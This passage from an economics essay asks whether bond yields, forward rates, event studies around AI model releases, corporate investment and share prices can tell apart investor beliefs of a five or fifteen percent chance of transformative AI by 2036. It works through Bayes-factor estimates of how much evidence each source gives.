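As before, ρ is impatience, σ is curvature and g is expected growth. The new term δ is the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. Var measures uncertainty about long-run growth, and n is the number of years the forward rate covers.

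Uncertainty about growth has a larger effect on forward rates that cover more years, while expected growth and the chance of an extreme outcome affect all forward rates equally. If AI releases made investors less certain about growth, the longest forward rates should fall most. In the TIPS data, all the forward rates fell by nearly the same amount, about 0.098 percentage points per release, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty contributed little to the decline.

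If only expected growth changed, and curvature is 2, investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 percentage points per release. If only the chance of an extreme outcome changed, they lowered their estimate of its yearly chance by 0.098 percentage points per release. Both could also have changed.

Nominal bonds gained relative to inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity at maturities of nine years or more, though the gain was only marginally significant at nine years and clearer at longer maturities. A change in expectations about extreme outcomes can't be the only explanation, because it would have changed the prices of both kinds of bond in the same proportion. Investors may also have lowered their inflation forecasts.

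The belief change for each release is modest, but the changes add up over 30 releases. Together they would mean either that expected growth fell by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the growth that rich economies normally have, or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points.

A chance can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start by believing in a yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance of at least 2.93 percent, or 26 percent over ten years. That belief would have added almost three points to forward rates in late 2022. Ten-year and thirty-year real yields were both about 1.4 percent in December 2022, so without AI the forward rate would have been about minus 1.5 percent. Investors would then have given up nearly all of this belief during three years of rapid AI progress.

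Overlapping windows probably inflate these totals. The conversion from yields to beliefs uses simple averages instead of the regression, so one day's change in yields counts toward every release whose window includes that day. The thirty windows add up to 1,800 daily changes, but the whole period has only about 800 trading days. In 2025, the average day counts almost four times. Some of the effect attributed to each release therefore comes from nearby releases, and the figures per release are probably too high as well.

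Andrews and Farboodi also doubt the totals. They call the model's assumptions implausible and consider other explanations for falling yields, such as savers who fear losing out to AI or an improvement in the government's finances. They conclude that investors "take seriously the possibility of broad, economy-wide impacts from AI", but that they can't tell from the data which explanation is right. They define transformative AI as any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, so their conclusion could hold even if no investor expects 30 percent growth or extinction.

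### Open and closed models

Almost all of these releases were closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The open releases include models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

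The table shows how much yields changed from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, adjusted for the general trend. The ranges for TIPS cover estimates for several days after the release.

| Bond | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury | −0.20 points | +0.13 points | 0.32 points |
| Thirty-year Treasury | −0.18 points | +0.13 points | 0.30 points |
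| Thirty-year TIPS | −0.07 to −0.10 points | +0.07 to +0.09 points | 0.15 to 0.18 points |

When Björkegren combined both kinds of release into one broad sample, the effect on yields was close to zero and not statistically significant. This largely resolves the puzzle of the implausible totals.

Yields moved in opposite directions around open and closed model releases, even though the models use similar technology and the Metaculus forecasts moved in similar ways around both. If yields responded only to how close advanced AI seemed, they should have moved in the same direction. Investors may think that open models spread the gains from AI more widely, or lead more companies to borrow and invest. The release dates may also have coincided with unrelated news.

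The evidence is stronger for a difference between open and closed releases than for a rise in yields around open ones. For the thirty-year Treasury, the p-value is below 0.01 for the difference and 0.06 for the rise. The rise is harder to distinguish from the general trend with windows of five days on each side, or with controls for other news. Björkegren also found that the study's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 91 or 92 percent of the time in simulations, so the p-values are probably somewhat too low.

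Open models also tend to be less capable, and many come from China. Björkegren tested whether capability or country of origin explained the movements in yields and found no consistent pattern. It also made little difference whether the Metaculus forecast moved earlier or later, although this distinction matters most in Andrews and Farboodi's results. The two studies use different samples, but if yields reacted strongly to news about the pace of AI, both should probably have found some sign of that.

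### Yields rose between releases

Christensen and Rudebusch object that windows of 31 or 61 trading days let in too much unrelated news. They think investors with money at stake would form a view of a new model quickly, so they used three-day windows for the 26 release dates up to September 2025. (They also moved one date, because Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024 and not in January 2025.)

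Even in these short windows, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by an average of 1.3 basis points a day, or almost 4 per release, though the result is only marginally significant. Lustig, Kung and Paron studied 17 releases and found a larger fall in the ten-year nominal yield, of 6.6 basis points over three days and 9 over fifteen. It is reassuring that both studies found a fall, but they share many of the same releases and so are not independent.

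The ten-year TIPS yield fell by almost one percentage point in total over the 26 short windows. But it rose by about 1.6 points between January 2020 and September 2025, so it must have risen by about 2.6 points on all other days. Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates of the neutral rate also fell around AI releases, by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total, but rose by between 1 and 1.5 points overall from their lows in 2020 and 2021.

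PIMCO found something similar in a commentary republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The forward real rate for years six to ten rose by about one percentage point from January 2023 to mid-2026, but it fell by a total of about one percentage point on the 43 days when a major AI model came out.

Yields fell around Federal Reserve meetings as well as AI releases. In three-day windows around Fed meetings since 2020, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by a total of about 1.2 points. Christensen and Rudebusch found that news about government borrowing accounted for only about a fifth of the rise in the neutral rate, and they call the rest a puzzle.

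The falls in yields around model releases don't show that AI has lowered yields overall. Investors also learn about AI between releases, from research, rumors and companies' spending plans. If this news steadily raised their expectations and the finished models then fell slightly short, the standard theory would predict that yields rise between releases and dip at each one. The Metaculus forecasts are evidence against this explanation, since yields fell most when forecasters thought AI was moving faster. But those forecasters and bond traders may have had different expectations before each release.

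### What a reaction reveals about beliefs

Bond markets probably react to AI news, and share prices offer some further evidence. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), shares that usually move with AI did better than others in the days around 29 releases by leading labs, and the effect was weaker for 36 releases by other companies. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price, but comparing more and less exposed companies can reveal effects that don't show up in a whole index.

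The same move in bond yields can mean that investors have become either more or less confident that transformative AI is coming. Suppose a release lowers the ten-year real yield by 0.1 percentage points. If everyone expects to share in explosive growth and utility is logarithmic, investors must have lowered their estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 by about 1.5 percentage points. But if the curvature of utility is 2 and each saver sees a 40 percent chance that AI would halve their consumption, the same fall means investors raised their estimate by about 1.5 points.

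Even if the direction were clear, an event study would measure only changes in belief. If the yearly chance of extinction falls by 0.1 percentage points, forward rates fall by about 0.1 points whether the chance started at 0.5 percent or 1.5 percent. The original chance must have been at least as large as the fall, but that rules out very little when the fall is so small. Investors who learned nothing surprising from a new model would have no reason to trade when it came out, whether they had been confident of a five percent chance by 2036 or a fifteen percent chance.

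## Whether rate data can tell five percent from fifteen

Event studies measure changes in belief, so estimating whether investors now put the chance at five percent or fifteen requires the level of yields. On December 3, 2026, the ten-year TIPS yield was 2.95 percent. In the growth case, a five percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 adds 0.34 percentage points to the ten-year yield, and a fifteen percent chance adds 1.05. The observed yield is therefore consistent with a fifteen percent chance if the yield without AI would be 1.9 percent, and with a five percent chance if it would be 2.6 percent.

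Baselines of about 1.9 percent and 2.6 percent are both easy to defend. The first adds half a point of term premium to the St. Louis Fed's average neutral-rate estimate of 1.43 percent, and the second adds 0.9 points to the Laubach-Williams estimate of 1.7 percent. Whether rate data can tell a five percent chance from a fifteen percent chance therefore depends on how precisely anyone can know the baseline.

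### How the Bayes factor works

A Bayes factor converts that precision into a measure of evidence. It is the probability of the observed yield if investors believe the chance is fifteen percent, divided by its probability if they believe the chance is five percent. An analyst multiplies the starting odds between the two hypotheses by this factor. If the odds start even, a factor of three makes them three to one, or 75 percent against 25. A factor of ten, which a common rule of thumb treats as strong evidence, makes them 91 percent against 9.

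Suppose the analyst's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size (standard deviation) of s. The errors include everything the analyst gets wrong about what the yield would be without AI. Let d be the gap between the yields that the two beliefs predict. The bell curve's formula then gives:

log Bayes factor = d × (actual yield − midpoint of the two predictions) / s²

With a baseline of 2.25 percent, a five percent chance of transformative AI implies a yield of 2.59 percent, and a fifteen percent chance implies 3.30 percent. The actual yield, 2.95 percent, is midway between them, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the yield favors neither belief. If the prediction error has a standard deviation, s, of one percentage point, a baseline of 1.9 percent gives a factor of 1.3 in favor of fifteen percent, and a baseline of 2.6 percent gives a factor of 1.3 in favor of five.

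The formula also shows how much evidence to expect before looking at the yield. If one of the two beliefs is correct, the actual yield will on average be half the gap away from the midpoint, on the correct side. Putting d/2 into the formula gives:

expected log Bayes factor = d² / 2s²

The table converts this into typical Bayes factors. The gap is 0.71 points for the ten-year yield in the growth case and 1.11 in the extinction case. For a thirty-year bond it is only 0.37 points if investors expect the risk to end in 2036.

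| Typical error (s) | Ten-year yield, growth | Ten-year yield, extinction | Thirty-year yield, no risk after 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 points | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 points | 2.7 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 0.33 points | 10 | About 290 | 1.9 |

In the growth case, with an s of one point, the ten-year yield typically turns even odds into 56 percent against 44. It would favor the wrong belief about 36 percent of the time, and it would favor the right one by a factor of ten or more about one time in 500.

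Real analysts consider more than two possibilities, but the ten-year yield still does little to narrow their estimates. Suppose an analyst's best guess is that investors see a ten percent chance of transformative AI, with a typical error of five percentage points either way. If s is one point, seeing the yield would reduce that error only to 4.7 percentage points.

The analyst needs an error s of about 0.33 percentage points in the growth case, or 0.52 in the extinction case, to expect a factor of ten. Halving s quadruples the expected log factor.

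### How large the error is

The neutral rate is the largest source of error. Liberty Street Economics' *A Window into Bond Investors’ Uncertainty About R‑Star* (2026) describes a model of investors who see interest rates, inflation and growth but can't tell lasting trends from temporary movements. For example, they might split a 5 percent short-term rate into 2 points of trend and 3 points of temporary movement. The 95 percent band around their estimate of the neutral rate extends 1.7 points on each side, which implies a standard error of about 0.87 points.

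The range of published estimates suggests a similar figure. The St. Louis Fed's six measures span a little over two percentage points, which is the typical spread of six random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. One of the six still contains a term premium, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

Other errors come on top. The three best-known estimates of the term premium differ by about half a point, which suggests a typical error of 0.3. The liquidity premium might add 0.15 in calm markets. Temporary movements in yields add about 0.23 even after a year of averaging. If these errors are independent, their squares add up:

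s² = 0.87² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.23²

This gives an s of 0.96 points. Even if the neutral rate were known exactly, the other three errors would leave an s of 0.41 and a typical Bayes factor of 4.6 in the growth case.

There is a good argument for a smaller s. Yields depend on the neutral rate that investors perceive, not the true one. An analyst using the same public data will probably make some of the same mistakes as investors, and shared mistakes don't matter here. If this cut the neutral-rate error to 0.4 points, s would be about 0.6.

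The baseline has to come from data that don't already include any effect of AI, so we can't reduce the error further by taking both the neutral rate and the term premium from a model fitted to bond prices. Errors in those two estimates offset each other almost perfectly, but only because the model makes the estimates add up to the actual yield, including any effect of AI.

A reasonable range for s is therefore 0.6 to 1 point, which gives a typical Bayes factor between 1.3 and 2 in the growth case. Even 1 point may be too low, since Chow and colleagues' simple model missed the thirty-year rate by 1.2 points at the end of 2022, although an analyst who used neutral-rate estimates should do better.

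### Large and small probabilities

The same data can distinguish beliefs that are far apart. With a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2036, the ten-year yield should be about 3.4 percentage points higher than with a 10 percent chance. The table compares several pairs of beliefs in the growth case.

| Chances of arrival by 2036 | Gap in the ten-year yield | Typical Bayes factor, s = 1 | Typical Bayes factor, s = 0.6 |
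|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 percent | 0.69 points | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 and 15 percent | 0.71 points | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 and 25 percent | 1.13 points | 1.9 | 6 |
| 5 and 30 percent | 1.89 points | 6 | About 140 |
| 10 and 50 percent | 3.36 points | Nearly 300 | Millions |

With an s of one point, an analyst can expect a factor of ten only when comparing five percent with about 33 percent or more. The analyst can't even reliably use rates to distinguish a ten percent chance from no chance.

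The largest factors in the table are implausibly large because they depend on the bell curve being accurate for very rare errors. With an s of one point, errors of 3.4 points or more should occur less than one time in a thousand. But in 2008 the liquidity premium on TIPS alone reached about 3.5 points. Allowing for such episodes would reduce a factor of 300 considerably, and a factor in the millions by far more.

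Even so, if the model used by Chow and colleagues is right, the comparison supports their original claim that markets were rejecting very short timelines. The predicted rates were so far apart that an error of a point or two in the baseline hardly mattered. An error of that size would matter when testing for a ten percent chance by 2036.

### When the model may be wrong

So far, the only uncertainty considered has been about the baseline. The model that links beliefs to yields could also be wrong, and accounting for this reduces the largest Bayes factors the most.

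Suppose there is some chance that beliefs about AI don't affect yields, perhaps because savers don't look that far ahead. A low yield is then no longer strong evidence against a 50 percent chance, since investors could hold that belief without moving the yield. The table shows the Bayes factors when s is one point and the yield equals the standard model's prediction for the lower of the two beliefs.

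| Chance that beliefs don't affect yields | Factor for 10 percent over 50 | Factor for 5 percent over 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 300 | 1.29 |
| 5 percent | 23 | 1.27 |
| 10 percent | 12 | 1.26 |
| 20 percent | 6 | 1.22 |
| 50 percent | 2.3 | 1.13 |

A 10 percent chance that the model fails limits the first factor to about 12, however far apart the two predictions are. Better estimates of the baseline can't raise this limit much. To raise it, an analyst would need better evidence that yields respond to beliefs about AI.

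The limit applies mainly to low yields. If the ten-year yield were four points above its baseline, a model in which beliefs don't matter would not explain it, and the factor in favor of 50 percent would still be nearly 300, although some other shock might explain the yield. High yields could therefore be stronger evidence for short timelines than low yields can be against them.

Yields could also fall as transformative AI becomes more likely, as in Maresca's model of unequal gains, whose abstract Marginal Revolution posted. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the standard model is right, a 20 percent chance that yields don't respond, and a 20 percent chance that they fall by as much as the standard model predicts they will rise. If the yield is exactly what the standard model predicts for a fifteen percent chance of transformative AI, the Bayes factor in favor of fifteen percent over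 five is 1.12. Someone who started with even odds would then put 53 percent on fifteen and 47 percent on five.

Yields are also hard to interpret because the strength of their response to a given probability is uncertain. A race for capital like the one Maresca describes would strengthen the response, while a delay between invention and growth would weaken it. If the response were twice as strong as the standard model predicts, a five percent chance would add 0.68 points to the ten-year yield. If it were half as strong, a fifteen percent chance would add only 0.53 points, so the higher yield would go with the lower probability.

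### Why more daily data hardly helps

Bond markets produce a new yield every trading day, but an analyst cannot settle the question simply by collecting more of them, because the errors are not independent from day to day. If they were, a year of 250 readings would multiply the expected log Bayes factor by 250. Even with an s of one point, the typical factor for five against fifteen percent would have 28 digits.

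That result is absurd because the main error is nearly the same every day. If the true neutral rate is 0.8 percentage points higher than the analyst thinks, it will still be about 0.8 points higher tomorrow. Measuring the yield 250 times makes the average yield more precise but doesn't correct the analyst's estimate of the neutral rate.

Averaging over months removes some temporary movements, but they are a small part of the problem. Suppose the neutral-rate error is 0.87 percentage points and a single month's temporary movement is typically 0.36. If these were the only errors, removing the temporary movements completely would raise the typical Bayes factor only from 1.33 to 1.40.

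More years of data help somewhat more, but they accumulate slowly, and even hindsight helps little. When the investors in the Liberty Street Economics model can use the whole history from the early 1960s to 2022 to estimate the neutral rate at each date, the 95 percent band narrows only from 1.7 to 1.3 points on each side, and the standard error falls from 0.87 to 0.66 points. If this were the only error, the typical factor for five against fifteen percent would rise from 1.4 to 1.8. An analyst in the 2050s looking back at the yields of 2026 might therefore still be unsure whether investors had believed the chance was five or fifteen percent.

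### Changes over time

Looking at changes in yields removes any error that stays constant over time. But it tests only whether investors' estimated probability of transformative AI rose from five to fifteen percent. To tell which of those probabilities they hold now, an analyst would also need to know what they believed at the start.

A change in the yield is better evidence of a change in belief when the belief changes quickly. If investors raised their probability from five to fifteen percent within a month, the yield would rise by 0.71 points, more than three times its usual monthly movement. The typical Bayes factor favoring a change in belief over no change would be more than 500. If the same change in belief took a year, the factor would be 1.7, because the yield ordinarily moves about that much in a year. Over two years, the factor would be only 1.3.

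To reach a factor of ten for a one-year change, an analyst would have to explain about 78 percent of the ordinary variation in yearly changes. In Chow and colleagues' regressions, expected growth explained no more than 10 percent of the variation in changes. Adding data on monetary policy and government borrowing would help, but economists disagree about how strongly yields respond to either.

Recessions make the problem worse. In *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (2026), Cúrdia reports that the San Francisco Fed's medium-run neutral rate fell by nearly 5 percentage points in the first year of the 2008 financial crisis and by nearly 4 during the pandemic. If investors expected half of a 5-point fall to reverse every 1.4 years, the neutral rate they expected over the next decade would still average about one point lower. So one recession could hide a rise from five to fifteen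 percent in the chance investors assign to transformative AI.

Event studies avoid much of this noise, but the direction of a move in yields doesn't reveal which way beliefs changed.

### A hump in forward rates

Comparing forward rates for different years is more promising, because an error in the neutral rate affects most of them about equally and cancels out. If investors expect transformative AI either by the end of 2036 or not at all, forward rates should rise until 2036 and fall afterwards.

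In the growth case, a five percent chance raises the forward rate for the end of 2036 by 0.49 points and the rate for the end of 2041 by 0.12, a drop of 0.37 points. With a fifteen percent chance, the drop is 1.17 points. The two drops differ by 0.80 points, slightly more than the gap for the ten-year yield. An analyst would need an s of at most 0.37 points to expect a factor of ten. If the AI always caused extinction, the difference would be 1.24 points, and s could be as high as 0.58.

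The US Treasury has issued no inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) that mature in 2037, 2038 or 2039. TipsWatch's *Looking to invest in longer term TIPS* (2023) explains that the Treasury stopped selling thirty-year TIPS after 2001 and started again only in 2010. New ten-year bonds fill the gap one year at a time, and those sold in 2026 mature in 2036. The next maturity is February 2040. The prices of the bonds on either side of the gap can be used to calculate the average forward rate across it, but not to tell whether forward rates drop sharply at its start or decline gradually. Published yield curves draw a smooth line across the gap, which would flatten a sharp drop.

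The other problem is that 2036 is just a date forecasters chose. If investors expect the yearly chance of arrival to stay the same after it, there is no hump, so the test would fail for the people most likely to take transformative AI seriously.

Term premiums also vary with maturity, so they don't fully cancel. Covitz and Engstrom (2026), in *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much in the past*, studied the forward rate for the tenth year ahead, close to where a hump would peak. They subtracted expected inflation, compensation for inflation risk and the expected real short-term rate from this nominal rate, and found that the remainder, the real risk premium, had risen by about two percentage points in a few years. A 19 percent chance of explosive growth within ten years would add about as much to a forward rate that far ahead.

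Covitz and Engstrom attribute the rise to two risks. Shortages like those of 2021 and 2022 might return, forcing the Federal Reserve to raise rates during a recession, and investors might lose confidence in the government's finances. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will reach nearly 120 percent of GDP in about ten years, a higher share than after World War II. Both risks are plausible explanations for the part of the rise that other factors left unexplained, but Covitz and Engstrom did not test whether beliefs about AI could explain it instead. A new belief in transformative AI would also raise distant real rates without raising expected inflation, which is the pattern they found.

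The hump test could still remove some of this premium. Worries about public debt should affect the forward rate for 2041 at least as much as the rate for 2036, so subtracting one rate from the other would cancel much of the effect. But if the effect grows with maturity, it could raise later forward rates enough to hide a real hump.

### Other countries

Transformative AI would affect savers everywhere, so averaging real yields across countries should keep its effect while reducing the influence of local events. Local differences are large; British and German real yields, for example, are almost two percentage points apart.

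Averaging across countries has limited benefit because many errors are common to all rich countries, which have aged together, faced the same pandemic inflation and competed for the same global savings. If s is 0.8 points for one country and half of the error variance is common to all countries, averaging ten of them raises the typical Bayes factor for five against fifteen percent from 1.5 to 2.0. Averaging an unlimited number raises it only to 2.2.

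Subtracting one country's yield from another's would remove the errors they have in common, but it would also remove the effect of a belief that investors in both countries share. It would work only if investors expected AI to benefit savers in one country much more than in the other, and the analyst knew how much more.

Other countries may be more useful for testing the model itself. Chow and colleagues suggest studying places where growth varied much more than in recent American data, such as the fast-growing economies of East Asia. South Korea's income per person rose about thirteenfold between 1960 and 1990, or nearly 9 percent a year. If real rates were much higher in such places because people expected growth, the model would be less likely to fail. But real rates are hard to measure in countries that had no inflation-linked bonds.

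### Investment and share prices

Companies' spending is another source of evidence. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in buildings and equipment in 2022. This spending rose to $381 billion in 2025 and was forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how productive AI would have to become to justify such spending.

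In their model, companies invest until another dollar of capital earns just enough to cover its financing and wear. If AI becomes twice as productive, they want twice as much capital. Wachter and Wachter start with $620 billion of AI capital, of which a quarter wears out each year, and compare it with total investment of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Total investment has to cover both the increase in capital and its replacement as it wears out:

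total investment = K × [0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B]

Here K is the initial capital and B is the factor by which productivity rises. Solving for B gives about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter call a jump of this size a boom. They assume a 50 percent chance of a further boom in each of 2029 and 2030, to represent maximum uncertainty.

For the years after 2030, they estimate the chance of a boom from share prices. In May 2026, the S&P 500's dividend yield was about 1 percent and the thirty-year TIPS yield was 2.7 percent. They assume that investors require another 5 points above the TIPS yield for the risk of holding shares, which makes a total return of nearly 8 percent. Since dividends yield only about 1 percent, investors must expect them to grow by about 7 percent a year. Each boom raises productivity by 170 percent, so that growth requires about a 4 percent chance of a boom each year.

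A 4 percent yearly chance amounts to 34 percent over ten years, but it isn't an estimate of the chance of transformative AI. Even in Wachter and Wachter's singularity scenario, where booms occur in both 2029 and 2030, AI adds 58 percent to GDP by 2030. That is about 8 percent a year, far below 30 percent.

The estimate also depends on the equity premium, which nobody can observe. Raising the assumed premium by one percentage point raises the implied chance of an AI boom by about 0.6 percentage points a year. A five percent chance by 2036 is about 0.5 percent a year and a fifteen percent chance is about 1.6, so a two-point error in the premium would move the estimate by slightly more than the difference between them. The calculation also uses the TIPS yield, so it isn't independent of the interest rate evidence. If government borrowing pushes that yield up and dividend yields stay the same,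 the implied chance of a boom rises too.

Investment alone, like bond yields, is a poor way to distinguish between small chances of a boom. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies want about 78 percent more capital when the chance of a boom next year is 50 percent than when it is zero. But raising the yearly chance from 0.5 to 1.6 percent makes them want only about 1.5 percent more. On a capital stock of $1.7 trillion, that is about $25 billion. This is small compared with spending in 2027 alone, which is estimated at $1,090 billion, and no company has published formal guidance for that year.

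Companies could also be wrong or investing for other reasons. Wachter and Wachter mention a possible bubble, and a possible race in which each company builds as if it will win most of the market. Repeating the calculation for each company gives a productivity factor of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. At least some of this difference probably reflects the companies' ambitions to take business from each other.

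Their interest-rate results give another reason to doubt the size of the standard prediction. They use preferences that separate curvature, which governs saving over time, from risk aversion. With a curvature of 1 and risk aversion of 3, a 4 percent yearly chance of a boom raises the safe rate by about half a percentage point, even when AI makes up the whole economy. With risk aversion of 1, as in ordinary log utility, the rise is almost two points. More risk-averse people save more because they don't know whether the boom will come, which offsets most of the effect of higher expected growth. Lower fear of default could offset another 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in Treasury yields.

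The equity premium, by contrast, rises by about three points with risk aversion of 3. That could make beliefs about AI easier to detect in the equity premium than in interest rates, but investors' expected return on shares is even harder to measure than the neutral rate, and other risks also affect it.

Combining several kinds of evidence would help if their errors were independent, because Bayes factors from independent sources multiply. About nine such sources, each with a typical factor of 1.3, would give a combined factor of ten. Bond yields in different countries, share prices and corporate investment all depend on many of the same forces, so together they are equivalent to far fewer than nine independent sources.

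### Markets designed for the question

Chow and colleagues also propose creating markets in long-run economic growth, for example through GDP-linked bonds or contracts that pay only if growth passes a threshold. Such a contract could avoid the baseline problem. Andrews and Farboodi show that comparing the prices of two assets that pay on the same date removes some of their shared influences, and an unknown neutral rate would cancel in the same way.

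Suppose a contract pays $100 of today's purchasing power at the end of 2036, but only if explosive growth has begun by then. With log utility, it should cost 1.7 percent as much as an ordinary inflation-linked bond with the same payment if investors see a five percent chance of explosive growth, and 5.6 percent as much if they see a fifteen percent chance. The contract's price is more than three times as high at fifteen percent as at five, while the bond's price differs by only about 7 percent.

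The contract's price would still be ambiguous, because a dollar is worth less to people who have become rich. A relative price of 3 percent could mean a 15 percent chance if curvature is 2, or a 9 percent chance if curvature is 1. Traders would also have to trust the seller to pay in ten years. If the contract were thinly traded, its price could easily be off by two cents on the dollar, which is half the gap between the prices the two beliefs imply. The contract also couldn't measure the chance of extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the payout.
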